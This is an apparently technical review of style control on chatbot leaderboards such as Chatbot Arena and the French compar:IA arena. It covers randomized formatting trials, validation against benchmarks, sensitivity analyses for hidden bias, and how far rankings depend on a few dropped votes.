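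In Arena's August 2024 post introducing style control, Li and colleagues called their analysis observational and said they hoped to run "prospective randomized trials" of length, Markdown and other features. Arena does not appear to have published any results from such trials. When Chen and colleagues extended the method to sentiment in April 2025, they still described the analysis as observational. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues recommended that arenas either standardise formatting or randomly vary it across otherwise identical content.

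### A trial that an arena could run

Formatting is easier to test than other aspects of style because the site can remove it without changing a word. In a random sample of ordinary battles, the site could pick one of the two answers at random and display it as plain text. Voters would not know that a test was under way or which models they were comparing. The site should leave out prompts that ask for a particular layout, along with code and tables, because removing the formatting there could damage the content.

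A simpler test would show voters the same answer twice, once formatted and once plain, which would keep content exactly equal but probably make the style coefficient too large for ordinary battles. With only the layout to choose between, voters would probably pay more attention to it than they do when the answers also differ in content.

If the battles are fairly even, the 95% margin on the effect after *n* votes is about

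$$\frac{3.9}{\sqrt n}\ \text{in log-odds, or}\ \frac{680}{\sqrt n}\ \text{rating points}$$

Formatting is more useful for some tasks than others, so the site should estimate its effect separately for each kind of prompt. The table shows how precise the estimates would be if a trial collected as many votes per task as Zilinskas and colleagues had in their French data.

| Task | Votes | 95% margin on the effect |
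|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | ±3 points |
| Writing | 12,587 | ±6 points |
| Code | 9,749 | ±7 points |
| Advice | 2,618 | ±13 points |
| Translation | 2,451 | ±14 points |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | ±18 points |

An arena would probably alter only a small share of its battles, so collecting enough votes on the rarer tasks could take a long time. The margins of error are also correct only if every vote is independent. The French release has no user identifiers, so nobody can tell how many votes came from the same people. A trial should record an anonymous identifier for each voter and widen the margins to allow for repeat voters.

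To test length, a person or a language model has to write a shorter and a longer version of each answer with the same claims. If the two versions differ in length by 1 standard deviation, about 6,100 votes would be enough to estimate the length coefficient to within ±0.05. An estimate of 0.15 would then have an interval from 0.10 to 0.20, which is below the 0.23 at which A and B change places. If the versions differ by only half a standard deviation, the same precision would take about 24,600 votes.

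Editing can itself make an answer worse. Suppose that length is worth 0.15 but that any edited text loses 0.10 because the editor blurs a few points. Comparing original answers with shortened ones would then give 0.25, and the leaderboard would put B ahead by 3 points when A should lead by 14. To correct for this, the site can edit both versions, so that voters compare an edited short answer with an edited long one. The harm cancels if it is the same in both, but some error remains if shortening an answer damages it more than lengthening it does. The site can also measure the harm directly by testing originals against versions that the editor has rewritten at the same length.

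Someone also has to check that the two versions match in content. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses an automatic measure that could help. It estimates how much of one answer's content the other covers, and treats the rest as unique to the first answer. The estimate comes from BERTScore, which uses a language model to match passages with similar meanings. Two well-matched versions should each have very little unique content. But a measure of overall similarity could easily miss a changed dose or a dropped "not", so a person should also check the claims in at least a sample of the pairs.

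An editor also adds a delay, and on SEAL Showdown the slower answer tended to win when the other features were equal. The site would therefore have to hold both answers back until both were ready.

Such a trial could also explain why bold type is associated with more wins in one-message French conversations than in longer ones. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that headings and bold type help voters most when they have little else to judge by. If so, randomly adding or removing this formatting should change more votes in short conversations than in long ones. They propose recording, with users' consent, how long users spend on each answer and how they scroll, to see whether the formatting guides their attention. They acknowledge that this prediction does not come from research on learning. The meta-analysis they cite found no sign that the benefit of such cues depended on how much learners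 already knew.

Randomizing the formatting alone would not make that comparison fair, because the formatting might affect who continues the conversation. For example, users who find a plain answer hard to read might vote at once, so the longer conversations would contain a different mix of users in the plain and formatted groups. The site could avoid this by also randomizing when it asks for the vote, after one message for some users and after three for others.

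## Does agreement with other rankings show that the adjustment is right?

Randomised trials of style are still rare, so researchers usually defend an adjustment by showing that it brings a ranking closer to another ranking they trust. This is good evidence only if the trusted ranking is meant to measure the same thing as the adjusted one and does not share its errors. No published comparison clearly meets both conditions.

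### AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. Length control raised the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the models' ranks, from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical disagreement therefore fell from about 3.8 places to about 2.2. The increase in correlation had a p-value of 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Two cruder corrections for length also raised the correlation, to 0.95 and 0.96, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one regression.

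Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard". It was the largest public source of human votes, but they expected it to have its own biases, because internet users may focus on surface features. Arena had no style control at the time and, judging by LMSYS's later coefficients, its votes partly rewarded length. A perfect length correction should disagree with such votes when two models' responses differ a lot in length.

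In the running example, A leads B by 40 points in human votes, and B would lead by 12 at equal length. Suppose an AI judge agrees with the voters about everything except length, which it rewards at 0.80 per standard deviation, compared with the voters' 0.30.

| Ranking | Gap between A and B | Distance from the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes, raw | A by 40 | – |
| AI judge, raw | A by 127 | 87 |
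| AI judge, all of the length effect removed | B by 12 | 52 |
| AI judge, 0.50 of the 0.80 removed | A by 40 | 0 |

Fully controlling for length brings the judge's ranking closer to the votes, but partially controlling for it brings the ranking even closer. An operator who tuned the correction for the best agreement with Arena would leave the voters' own preference for length in the ranking. The fully controlled ranking orders A and B correctly for responses of equal length, but that order is the opposite of the one in the votes.

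If the judge and the voters agree on everything but length, removing the whole length effect improves the match with raw votes whenever the voters' preference for length is less than half the judge's. The rise to 0.98 therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge rewarded length much more than Arena's voters did. AlpacaEval's history fits this. Its designers did not control for length at first because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Developers then exploited the judge's bias, and Dubois and colleagues doubt that people could have been exploited to the same degree. The models that fell furthest in rank under length control were open models trained on preference data.

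That is a good reason to use length control when predicting Arena's ranking from an AI judge, which was AlpacaEval's purpose, but it doesn't support adjusting Arena's own votes.

A high correlation is also weak evidence about models that are close together. Among 38 models, swapping two neighbours changes the Spearman correlation by only 0.0002. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that under the Bradley-Terry model, pairs far apart in rank largely determine how accurate a ranking is, while mistakes on close pairs have little effect. Style control is most likely to reorder close pairs like A and B.

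### The same adjustment on both sides

For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues avoided the mismatch in AlpacaEval's test by applying style control to the human votes as well as to the AI judge's verdicts. The table shows how well several benchmarks matched Arena's votes on hard English prompts. The last column converts the published Kendall correlations into the number of model pairs, out of 190 among the 20 models, that the benchmark and Arena order differently.

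| Benchmark | Human ranking | Spearman correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, raw | Raw | 0.967 | 12 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | Style-controlled | 0.949 | 14 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.986 | 6 |
| MT-Bench | Style-controlled | 0.907 | 21 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.881 | 28 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Arena-Hard's assessment of models remains closely aligned with human preference once both are separated from style. Six disagreements remain between the two rankings, half as many as before the adjustment. If the judge and the voters have different tastes in style, removing both tastes should reduce disagreement in this way.

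The two adjusted rankings can also share an error. Suppose again that half of the 0.30 length coefficient comes from better content. If the votes and the AI judge's verdicts both reflect that content, both rankings will put B ahead by 12 points when A should lead by 14, so they will agree but both be wrong by 26 points. The rankings would also share an error if the votes and verdicts both favoured some unmeasured style, such as a confident tone.

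The two bottom rows show that these correlations depend on more than the adjustment. AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking matched the style-controlled votes on hard prompts less well than MT-Bench did, although MT-Bench has no length control. AlpacaEval correlated better with raw English votes on all kinds of prompt, at 0.919 to MT-Bench's 0.899. AlpacaEval uses fairly simple instructions and does not control for Markdown, and either could explain its poor match on hard prompts. A high correlation on its own is weak evidence that an adjustment is right, just as AlpacaEval's lower correlation is weak evidence that length control made it worse.

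Li and colleagues warn that Spearman correlation can hide how uncertain a ranking is. MT-Bench's correlation with Arena was about 0.90, but its scores could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs.

### The French ranking and capability benchmarks

Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on voters' taste in style. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven such benchmarks, using scores collected by the research organisation Epoch AI. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each benchmark with the raw ranking, the ranking adjusted for five formatting features, and the ranking adjusted for all 13 features.

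| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting | All 13 | Change with formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
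| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. The benchmarks are far from independent because they measure overlapping abilities in many of the same models, so the evidence against the adjustment is weaker than the 1-in-64 chance of seven fair coins all landing the same way would imply. Every interval for the change includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath ends exactly at zero. The interval for the Epoch index also includes a gain as large as AlpacaEval's 0.04. Adjusting for all 13 features gave a lower correlation than the raw ranking on six benchmarks and a higher one only on Aider Polyglot,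 where just ten models matched.

Zilinskas and colleagues matched models only if they had the same name or a manual check showed that two names referred to the same build. They did not merge neighbouring releases or different levels of reasoning effort. This strict matching left only 10 to 38 of the 116 models in each comparison. Even models with identical names may have run with different system prompts or computing budgets in the two rankings. The Epoch comparison also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which style control moved by dozens of places on the live leaderboard, so it can't show whether those moves were improvements.

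Some readers will find the live ranking more believable with GPT-5.3 at the top. Zilinskas and colleagues treat this as face validity, because the expectation that GPT-5.3 should rank first comes from prior beliefs and other evaluations. The same controlled ranking puts Gemini 2.5 Flash 12th and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th, although Pro scores far higher on the Epoch index (155 to 140).

Formatting control brought the French ranking slightly closer to Arena's. Over 49 models, the correlation rose from 0.792 to 0.800 with Arena's raw ranking and from 0.768 to 0.808 with its style-controlled ranking. Over the 40 models in Arena's rankings for French prompts, it rose from 0.779 to 0.796 with the raw ranking and from 0.701 to 0.773 with the style-controlled one. The intervals for all four changes include zero. The gains were larger against the style-controlled rankings, as one would expect when both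 sites subtract points from heavy formatters, even if that subtraction is wrong. Adjusting for all 13 features lowered all four correlations compared with the raw French ranking.

### What a benchmark can validate

A style-controlled rating is meant to predict votes between answers of equal style, whereas a benchmark measures only how often a model is correct on a particular set of questions. Voters also care about whether an answer is complete, relevant and well explained, so a correct adjustment can lower a ranking's correlation with benchmark accuracy.

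Suppose that content quality and the amount of formatting each have a correlation of 0.6 with a mathematics benchmark across a group of models, perhaps because the best-funded developers work on both. Their correlation with each other is 0.2. If voters give formatting half as much weight as content, the raw ratings have a correlation of 0.75 with the benchmark. A perfect adjustment leaves only content quality in the ratings, and the correlation falls to 0.60.

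The lower French correlations could have arisen in this way, or because style control removed useful content. Agreement can also improve when the adjustment is wrong. If the wordiest models in an arena happened to be poor at mathematics, a penalty on length could improve agreement with a mathematics benchmark even if voters did not care about length.

Benchmarks are better at testing narrower claims. If an operator claimed that the style-controlled ranking was a better guide to which model answers difficult science questions correctly, GPQA Diamond would test that directly. The French comparison does not support such a claim for formatting control.

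### Rankings checked against known answers

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, studied whether pairwise comparisons can recover a ranking by accuracy. They had 10 to 27 models write free-form answers to each of five benchmarks with known answers, removing the options from multiple-choice questions. From each pair of answers, an AI judge that did not see the correct answer chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt turned these choices into Bradley-Terry ratings and compared these ratings with the models' accuracy.

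With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the two rankings disagreed on only 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, they disagreed on 20%. That is still far better than chance, even though the judge answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly.

Adding Arena's four original style features to the regression hardly changed the agreement, apart from a modest improvement on one benchmark. Remeli and Hardt conclude that bias towards style has a limited effect on rankings. This is reassuring for models that differ widely in ability. The models on one benchmark ranged from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, to GPT-4o, and a 52-point adjustment can't reverse a lead of several hundred points. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, though restoring such models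 on a set of school mathematics problems lowered the Kendall correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82. Leaderboards often need to separate models that are much closer in ability. Their voters also choose the answer they prefer, whereas the judge here was told to look for correctness.

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. Yet a ranking from these comparisons alone put about 84% of model pairs in the order of their accuracy. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this agreement to what they call echo, in which a model reaches its final answer and then keeps repeating itself or invents further questions. Echo was more common in wrong answers.

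They then added echo to one answer in each of 500 pairs. The judge, this time OpenAI's o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. Adding echo to A cut this to 29%, and adding echo to B raised it to 81%.

Echo is almost purely a matter of presentation, since deleting the repeated text leaves the original answer intact. But less accurate models also tend to echo more, so a ranking can track accuracy partly because judges dislike echo. A ranking that compares models at equal style should remove this penalty, even though doing so would probably make it track accuracy less closely.

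### Tests with a known result

A more direct test of an adjustment uses answers for which the right result is known in advance. An operator could enter one model in the arena twice and either strip the formatting from one entry's answers or have an editor shorten them without removing any claims. The two entries would have the same content, so their style-controlled ratings should be equal. If the true effect of length is 0.15 per standard deviation and the leaderboard uses 0.30, an entry whose answers are 1 standard deviation longer will be rated 26 points below the other.

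The operator should leave the twins' battles out of the regression that estimates the style coefficient, because including them would help correct the error the test is meant to find. With 5,000 votes for each twin, the 95% margin on the gap between them would be about ±14 points, narrow enough to detect a 26-point error. The test would not detect a problem with tone or any other unmeasured style the twins share.

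Li and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on Arena-Hard by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions and treating each version as a separate model. The table shows each version's win rate against the benchmark's baseline, in per cent, and its gap from the ordinary version, in rating points.

| Instruction | Win rate, raw → controlled | Gap, raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | – |
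| Give as much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | +63 → −14 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | +3 → −50 |

Li and colleagues take the result for detail as a sign that style control neutralises the advantage of longer answers. The Markdown result is more troubling because style control lowered the heavily formatted version's score by 53 points, although its raw win rate was almost the same as the ordinary version's. The instruction may have made the content worse while the formatting made up for it, or the regression may have subtracted too much for formatting. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the model wrote new answers each time.

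The twins should meet ordinary opponents instead of each other, because voters probably give style more weight when the content is identical. In Remeli and Hardt's experiment, moving the echo from one answer to the other changed the judge's choices by 52 percentage points overall. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the change was 7 points, and the interval included zero.

An operator can also test battles in which the answers differ in substance, by pairing correct and incorrect answers to questions with known answers. In a random half of the pairs, the two answers have the same length. In the other half, an editor has made the correct answer 1 standard deviation longer without adding claims. Suppose that voters prefer the correct answer by 1.00 in log-odds at equal length and by 1.15 when it is longer. Subtracting the leaderboard's coefficient of 0.30 from 1.15 leaves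 0.85, so style control would underrate the longer correct answers by 0.15, or 26 points. Voters must be able to recognise the correct answers, because otherwise the test measures only how much they like length when they can't tell which answer is right.

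## How can one check whether a ranking would survive hidden bias?

The confidence intervals that leaderboards publish with their ratings cover only sampling error, which is how much a rating would vary if the same site collected new votes and ran the same regression. If the length coefficient includes the effect of good content, ratings from the new votes will be biased in the same way. Collecting more votes narrows the interval but does not reduce this bias.

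LMArena (Arena's name at the time) used its intervals to give each model a rank spread, the range of ranks it could hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The site had previously shown only the best rank, which favoured new models with few votes and wide intervals. In LMArena's example, four models could each have ranked first. The rank spread still assumes the regression is correct.

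Significance tests can't rule out hidden bias. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, the ratings of 87 of the 116 models in the French arena changed by a statistically significant amount. Most of those changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be in the wrong direction. To learn how much hidden bias a ranking can withstand, an operator has to assume some bias, recalculate the ratings and see which models change places.

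### Refitting the ratings for a range of quality slopes

The quality slope δ is the part of the length coefficient that comes from better content. If γ is the coefficient estimated from the votes, length itself is worth γ − δ. An operator can test the ranking in five steps:

1. Fit the style-controlled regression as usual and note γ.
2. Choose a range for δ that includes every value that seems plausible.
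3. Take one value of δ, fix the style coefficient at γ − δ, and refit the models' strengths.
4. Repeat in small steps across the range, recording every rank each model takes and the δ at which each pair changes order.
5. Repeat the whole calculation on resampled votes, estimating γ afresh each time, to add sampling error.

The table does this for models A and B and adds a third model, E, whose answers are 0.2 standard deviations longer than B's and whose raw lead over B is 5 points. Negative numbers mean B is ahead.

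| δ | Length coefficient used | A's lead over B | E's lead over B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −12 | −5 | B, E, A |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | +5 | −2 | A, B, E |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | +23 | +2 | A, E, B |
| 0.30 | 0 | +40 | +5 | A, E, B |

With δ at zero, the whole coefficient is a taste for length, and the result is the style-controlled rating. With δ equal to γ, none of it is, and the result is the raw rating. When there is only one style feature, a leaderboard that publishes both ratings has therefore published the two ends of this range. Between them, the gap between two models follows an almost straight line. If one model leads at both ends, it also leads everywhere in between. (Pairs that are nearly tied can be exceptions, because logistic regression bends the line slightly.)

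A model can have the same rank with and without style control but a different rank at values of δ in between. E is second in both the raw and the controlled ranking, but it is third when δ is between about 0.05 and 0.16, because A overtakes E before E overtakes B. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was fourth with and without style control, but it may not have been fourth at every value in between, given how far some other models moved.

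A and B swap places when δ passes about 0.07, which is 23% of the length coefficient. If more than that share reflects content, B should not be ranked first. B's lead is fragile because a slope of 0.07 isn't large. If being correct is again worth 1 in log-odds, accuracy would only have to rise by about 7 percentage points with each standard deviation of length to produce that slope.

Sampling error widens the range of δ over which neither model is clearly ahead. If every gap has a 95% margin of ±10 points, B is clearly ahead only when δ is below about 0.01, and A only when δ is above about 0.13. With that margin included, the possible results for δ from 0 to 0.30 run from B ahead by 22 points to A ahead by 50. For a full leaderboard, the operator can compute LMArena's rank spread at each value of δ and report each model's best and worst ranks across all of them. For ordinary linear regression,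 *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) expresses the bias from an omitted variable as the standard error multiplied by two numbers, which measure how closely the variable is related to the treatment and to the outcome. For Bradley-Terry ratings, resampling is simpler than using a formula of this kind.

A negative δ gives ratings outside the range between the raw and controlled ones, with B further ahead than under style control. At a δ of −0.15, B leads by 38 points. Wrong answers to factual questions are often the longer ones, so the δ values tested should include some negative ones. δ could also exceed 0.30, which would mean that voters dislike length once content is fixed. At 0.40, A would lead by 57 points. Agreement between the raw and controlled rankings does not show that the ranking would survive either case.

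The same approach works for unmeasured style, but the operator must assume a separate bonus or penalty for each model. With a warmth effect of 0.2 per standard deviation, B's 12-point lead would vanish if A's answers were about 0.35 standard deviations colder than their length predicts.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies a similar break-even calculation to a different leaderboard problem. Developers can test many private versions of a model and submit only the best one, as Meta did with 27 versions before a Llama 4 release, and outsiders rarely know how many there were. The paper calculates how many there could have been before the model's lead over a rival lost its statistical support. The answer depends on how similar the private versions were, so the paper reports it as a curve. One third-place claim on the Open LLM Leaderboard,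 which ranks models by benchmark scores, would lose its support if the developer had tested three or more versions. Of 394 claims comparing neighbouring models, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction. A leaderboard with style control could similarly publish the break-even δ for neighbouring models.

### Why several features need a search

With several style features, each coefficient has its own δ, and two models can have the same order in the raw and fully style-controlled rankings but the opposite order when only some features are corrected for. Suppose C's answers are 1 standard deviation longer than D's but have 1 standard deviation less bold type, and the coefficients are 0.30 for length and 0.20 for bold. C leads by 30 points on raw ratings. Full style control subtracts 52 points from that lead for length and adds 35 for bold, so C still leads by 13. But if voters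 like length for its own sake and bold type only because it comes with better content, the operator should subtract only the 52 points for length, which puts D ahead by 22.

If each of four coefficients is either kept in full or set to zero, there are 16 combinations, and the raw and controlled ratings are only two of them. With thirteen features, there are 8,192. The operator doesn't have to try them all to check a single pair of models. If all the coefficients are positive, the worst case for C against D is full control for every feature that C uses more than D, and no control for those it uses less.

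A model's worst rank is harder to find, because one set of δs has to apply to every model at once. The extreme may also lie between the ends of the range, as it did for E. An operator could draw several thousand random combinations of δs, estimate the ratings by subtraction, and run the full regression only for the most extreme results.

Controlling for one feature at a time, as Scale AI did on SEAL Showdown, doesn't replace this search, because leaving out a feature changes the coefficients of the others. LMSYS's list coefficient more than tripled in the regression without length, which put it far outside the range from zero to its value in the full regression.

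### Comparing many versions of the regression

A more common check is to fit several reasonable versions of the regression and see whether the results agree. Zilinskas and colleagues did this for vocabulary variety. Their main measure was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. A different measure of variety gave 12.7%. Leaving out French function words gave 11.7%, and leaving out capitalised words, as a rough way to exclude names, gave 13.3%. The association was positive in all four versions, so it doesn't depend on one formula, but its size varied.

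They also resampled whole weeks of votes instead of single battles, to allow for changes in users and models over time. The interval for bold type in the formatting regression widened only slightly, from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%.

Rankings were less stable than these coefficients. Mistral Large 2512 fell from third to 24th when the regression controlled for formatting, and it lost 33 places when the regression included all 13 features. Zilinskas and colleagues want arenas to choose in advance which adjusted rankings they will publish. Without that rule, an operator could try twenty lists of features and publish whichever ranking looked most believable.

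When different versions of a regression agree on a ranking, that is evidence only that the ranking doesn't depend on the choices that differ between them. Suppose an operator fits ten regressions and gets length coefficients from 0.28 to 0.32, with B ahead of A by 9 to 16 points in all ten. All ten regressions estimate the coefficient from ordinary votes, so every estimate includes the quality slope. If δ is 0.15, all ten wrongly rank B above A.

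Splitting the data has the same weakness. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) checks for length bias by separating the comparisons where a system gave the longer answer from those where it gave the shorter one. If clinicians prefer the system in both groups, they can't be choosing it only for its longer answers. If they prefer it only when its answer is longer, they may be responding to the length or to the extra clinical detail.

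### How strong would a hidden variable have to be?

Statisticians have several measures of how strong an unmeasured variable must be to overturn a result. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) explains that these measures define strength differently, so each leads to a different check. It also notes that the data alone can't refute even the assumption of no bias. No published study appears to have applied these formal methods to a style-controlled chatbot rating, so the calculations for chatbot votes below are illustrations.

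#### Coefficient stability

Economists often add control variables to a regression and check how far the coefficient of interest moves. If it hardly moves, they take this as a sign that unmeasured variables would not move it much either. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses an informal version of this check to study whether AI judges prefer answers from their own model family. Adding a term for answer length left the estimated favouritism virtually unchanged, so length probably does not explain the favouritism, though some other trait of the answers still could.

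Emily Oster's version of the method also takes into account how much the added variables improve the fit. A coefficient that stays put means little if the new variables explain almost nothing. In its simplest form, which assumes that hidden variables are as closely related to the treatment as the measured ones, the corrected coefficient is roughly

$$b_{\text{long}}-(b_{\text{short}}-b_{\text{long}})\,\frac{R^2_{\max}-R^2_{\text{long}}}{R^2_{\text{long}}-R^2_{\text{short}}}$$

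The "short" regression leaves out the added controls, and the "long" regression includes them. *R*² is the share of variation that a regression explains, and *R*²<sub>max</sub> is the share that the long regression would explain if it also included the hidden variables.

In the French votes, adding length and language cut the bold coefficient from 0.19 to 0.10 in log-odds while raising the share of correctly predicted votes by only 0.7 percentage points. If accuracy is a fair stand-in for *R*², and hidden features could add another 0.7 points, the formula would reduce the bold coefficient to about 0.02, so the coefficient is not stable by this standard.

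The method applies only loosely to votes. Two people shown the same pair of answers may choose differently, so nobody knows how much of the variation a complete regression could explain. Logistic coefficients also grow when a regression gains a useful predictor, a property called non-collapsibility. This growth can hide a fall due to confounding, making the coefficient look stable when it isn't. Hidden variables also may not resemble measured ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026), which connects the spread of results across specifications to formal sensitivity measures, repeats the warning that there is no inherent reason to infer the bias due to hidden variables from the bias due to measured ones.

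An arena could still use the idea to choose a range for δ. On questions with known answers, the operator could add a column for correctness and see how far the length coefficient falls. If it fell from 0.30 to 0.25, correctness would account for 0.05 of it. If completeness and other unmeasured content accounted for another 0.05, δ would be 0.10, which is enough to put A ahead of B. The operator should remove the correctness column before refitting the ratings, because a model deserves credit for being correct.

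#### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, from 2020, measures strength by partial *R*². *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) sets out the definition, which is the share of the remaining variation in one variable that another explains once the regression has accounted for everything else. The robustness value is the partial *R*² that a hidden variable would need with both the treatment and the outcome to reduce an estimate to zero (or by some other chosen amount). As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, a variable more weakly related to one of them would have to be more strongly related to the other. If *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *n* is roughly the number of observations, then

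$$f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{RV}=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right)$$

In the French regression with 13 features, the bold coefficient is more than nine standard errors from zero. But with 127,092 battles, *f* is only about 0.027 and the robustness value is about 2.6%. A hidden trait that explained 2.6% of the remaining variation in both bold type and votes would be enough to reduce the coefficient to zero.

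Whether 2.6% is reassuring depends on the hidden variable. Bold type explains less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in votes, so another style feature would have to be far more influential than bold to reach 2.6%. But correctness could easily be that influential. If it differs between the two answers in 40% of battles and adds 1 to the log-odds of winning, it explains 8 or 9% of the variation in votes. It could then account for the whole bold coefficient even if it explained less than 1% of the variation in bold type.

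Cinelli and Hazlett's formula is for linear regression. When most battles are fairly even, a linear model of the votes is a reasonable approximation, but the robustness value still applies to one coefficient, not a whole ranking. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) describes a generalisation by Chernozhukov and colleagues that bounds the bias without assuming a linear model. It applies to averages of a regression's predictions, so it would suit leaderboards that report average win rates, as AlpacaEval does, better than those that report strengths in log-odds.

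Liu and colleagues come closer to what an arena needs by deriving, for rankings by AI judges, an approximate formula for how leaving out bias terms jointly changes the candidates' scores and the judges' sensitivities. In one case they describe, with two model families, a change in the candidates' scores exactly cancels a change in the judges' favouritism, leaving every predicted vote the same. A regression that penalises large coefficients will still produce a single set of scores in this case, but which set it produces will depend on the penalty rather than the votes.

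#### E-values

VanderWeele and Ding's E-value, from 2017, measures strength by risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.5 means that something is 1.5 times as likely in one group as in another. For an effect with risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

$$E=\text{RR}+\sqrt{\text{RR}\,(\text{RR}-1)}$$

To explain away the whole effect, a hidden variable would need a risk ratio of at least *E* with both the cause and the outcome, or a weaker link with one and a stronger link with the other.

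In the running example, one standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.35. For common outcomes such as wins, the risk ratio is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio, here 1.16, which gives an E-value of 1.60 for the whole coefficient. Reversing the order of A and B requires only 23% of the coefficient to come from content, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.035 and an E-value of 1.23. Useful detail would be enough to reverse the order if it were 1.23 times as common in the longer answers and made a win 1.23 times as likely.

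*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) is the closest use of E-values in research on language models. It calculated them for cues that affect a model's choice when it compares two entities, such as places or people. The order of the two entities had an E-value of 3.28 for one small model. Popularity and co-occurrence had E-values of about 1.1 to 1.6, so a fairly weak hidden variable could explain their effects.

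E-values are easy to use with logistic models because they need only an odds ratio. But they don't show which hidden variables exist, so a reader still has to judge whether detail is likely to be 1.23 times as common in longer answers. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of open problems in causal inference, notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgements about how large a bias is plausible.

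#### Bounds on the controlled direct effect

Another approach gives a range for the answer instead of a measure of strength. In the running example's even split, A wins 48% of the battles in which the two answers are equally long. In the other half, A's answer is 2 standard deviations longer, and nobody observed how A would have done at equal length. Without any assumption, A's equal-length win rate in that half could be anything from 0 to 100%. Its overall equal-length win rate is therefore between 24% and 74%, so the rating gap could be anywhere from B ahead by about 200 points to A ahead by about 180.

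Two assumptions narrow this range considerably. If extra length with the same content never loses A votes, A would win at most its observed 63% of the second half after its answers were shortened, which lowers the upper limit to about 56%. If A's content compares at least as well with B's when A's answers are longer as when lengths are equal, A would win at least 48% of the second half, which raises the lower limit to 48%. The range now runs from B ahead by 12 points to A ahead by about 40. These endpoints are the style-controlled and raw gaps, because the two assumptions together mean that δ lies between zero and γ.

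Formal methods for direct effects are harder to apply to an arena. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) applies partial *R*² to direct effects estimated with linear regressions. It notes that Cinelli and Hazlett's original strategy doesn't immediately extend to several mediators. Arenas usually control for several mediators, and their outcome is a vote, so handling both the mediators and the outcome would take extra work.

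### Dropping or changing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbot rankings for a different weakness, dependence on a small number of votes. It looks for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the paper uses a formula that approximates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to confirm the change. On about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a laptop.

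The table gives the number of human votes that had to be dropped in five datasets. The last column uses ranks based on confidence intervals, so several models can share first place, and any change to that group counts as a change in first place.

| Dataset | All votes | Dropped to change the top score | Dropped to change the models tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
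| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the ranks of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, a GPT-4 model had lost to a much weaker one. MT-Bench was the most robust of these datasets, perhaps because it uses carefully written questions and expert voters.

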